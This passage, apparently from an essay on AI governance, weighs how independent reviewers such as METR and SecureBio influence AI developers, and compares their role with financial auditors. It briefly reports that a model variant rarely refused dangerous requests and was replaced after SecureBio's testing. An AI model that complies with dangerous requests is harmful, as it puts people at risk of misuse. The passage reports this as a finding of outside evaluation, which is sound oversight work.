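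Rosenbacke and colleagues' test is sensible for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, where a critical report a month later is almost useless. It is less convincing as a general measure of influence. They suggest that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything. SecureBio, for example, had no power over the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI replaced one variant of the model after SecureBio found that it rarely refused dangerous requests.

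METR's reviews of Anthropic therefore influence the company but don't make its policy enforceable. METR can't order Anthropic to comply or penalize it for not complying. It can give evidence to people who have such powers, including Anthropic's directors, the trustees who elect most of them, and California's Attorney General. That evidence is valuable because these people otherwise depend on what managers tell them, but they still have to be willing to act on it.

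Financial audits acquired their force in a similar way. An auditor can't close a company, but a listed company needs audited accounts to stay on a stock exchange, so an auditor's refusal to sign can ruin it. Governments, insurers or large customers could likewise refuse to deal with an AI model until an independent reviewer confirmed that the developer had followed its framework. A developer could also, without waiting for a new law, sign a contract with a reviewer in which it agreed not to release a model until the reviewer had finished testing it, and to pay a third party a large sum if it broke that agreement.
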